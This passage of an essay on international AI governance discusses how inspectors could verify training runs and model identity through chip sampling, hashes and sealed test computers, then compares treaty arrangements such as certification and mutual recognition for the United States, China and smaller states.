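If the secret run used 10% of the chips, checking 29 chips at random would be enough for the same confidence. Random checks therefore work well in data centres the inspector knows about, but they can't find undeclared ones, which was the problem in Iraq. They would also miss small models, such as the DNA model, which need far fewer chips.

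Training records don't show whether a model is dangerous, so an inspector needs to test the finished model and have some assurance that the developer isn't secretly using a different one. She would also want to see reports of past incidents and speak to staff in private, because employees may know about a hidden project long before any measurement reveals it.

### Evidence that does not reveal the model

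A developer that let a rival country's inspector copy its weights would give away its most valuable asset, but it can share much of the evidence without sharing the weights.

The simplest way to check that a model is the one inspectors tested is to use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A developer could give inspectors the hash of the model they tested. At a later visit, the inspectors could recalculate the hash from the model in use and compare the two. A match wouldn't show that every server was running that model, so the inspectors would have to choose which servers to check.

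Testing is harder because the developer wants to protect the model's weights and the inspectors want to keep their questions private. One solution is a sealed computer. The developer loads the model, the inspectors load the questions, and the computer outputs only the result.

British and Norwegian researchers built a device on this principle for nuclear disarmament. It let inspectors check whether a closed container held weapons-grade plutonium by measuring its radiation. The measurements might have revealed secrets about a warhead's design, so the device displayed only a green or red light.

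A pass-or-fail result reveals very little about a model. A hundred such results contain at most a hundred bits of information, while the weights of the largest Apertus model contain more than a trillion (16 bits for each of its 70 billion parameters). But even one result can matter. If a model failed a safety test on cyberattacks, a rival who saw the result would learn that the developer's country had a new weapon.

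Both sides also have to trust the computer. An American or Chinese chip might secretly copy the questions or the weights. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. The two sides could take apart a random sample of the machines before using the rest, or run the same test on one machine from each country and compare the results. Variety in chips would help here, because a single manufacturer could not corrupt both machines.

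These methods are at different stages of development. Developers could start sharing hashes and incident reports now. Sealed tests are possible on a small scale, but no pair of rival states has relied on one for a leading model. Verifying a whole training run would require changes to the chips or the software that controls them, as well as a reliable record of where the chips are. An agreement between the United States and China could begin with the evidence that is easiest to share, and its inspectors could ask for more as each side learned how the other behaved.

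### How much variety each arrangement leaves

A central body reduces legal variety most, because its members apply the same rules. Its effect on the models depends on the kind of rule it writes. A performance rule, such as a limit on uplift, would still allow models to differ, but a design rule could make them more alike everywhere.

Mutual recognition lets countries keep different laws and lets a developer sell an unusual model abroad without having it tested again. But it works best between countries whose regulators already trust each other, and these countries tend to have similar systems. A Swiss regulator may accept a French test of another transformer but hesitate to accept a Kenyan test of a new kind of machine.

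Certifying jurisdictions lets each country choose its own laws above the minimum, and it need not affect languages, trained values or ownership. The danger is that a small country will copy the EU's law word for word because auditors have already approved it. Bans on selling chips to uncertified countries would push those countries to develop their own, as American export controls have done in China. According to AsiaOne, Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence, though he thinks its own supply is probably many years behind. Each advance in Chinese chipmaking adds variety at the chip layer but also weakens the threat that the trade limits depend on.

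Regional networks require the least, so they leave the most variety at every layer. They suit matters where a country bears most of the results of its own choices, such as the values in a school's chatbot or the languages a ministry pays for. They offer little protection against a neighbour who publishes a model that can help spread a disease.

Of the four arrangements, only certification backed by trade limits could realistically bind a state that doesn't want to be bound, and then only if the state needs the members' markets or chips more than they need its own. That is true of Kenya, Chile and Switzerland, but not of the United States or China. Either of those two could decline to join a treaty or leave one, as North Korea did, and other countries could not easily change its mind, even by acting together. A limit will hold for the United States and China only while each believes the limit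 makes it safer and sees enough evidence that the other is complying.
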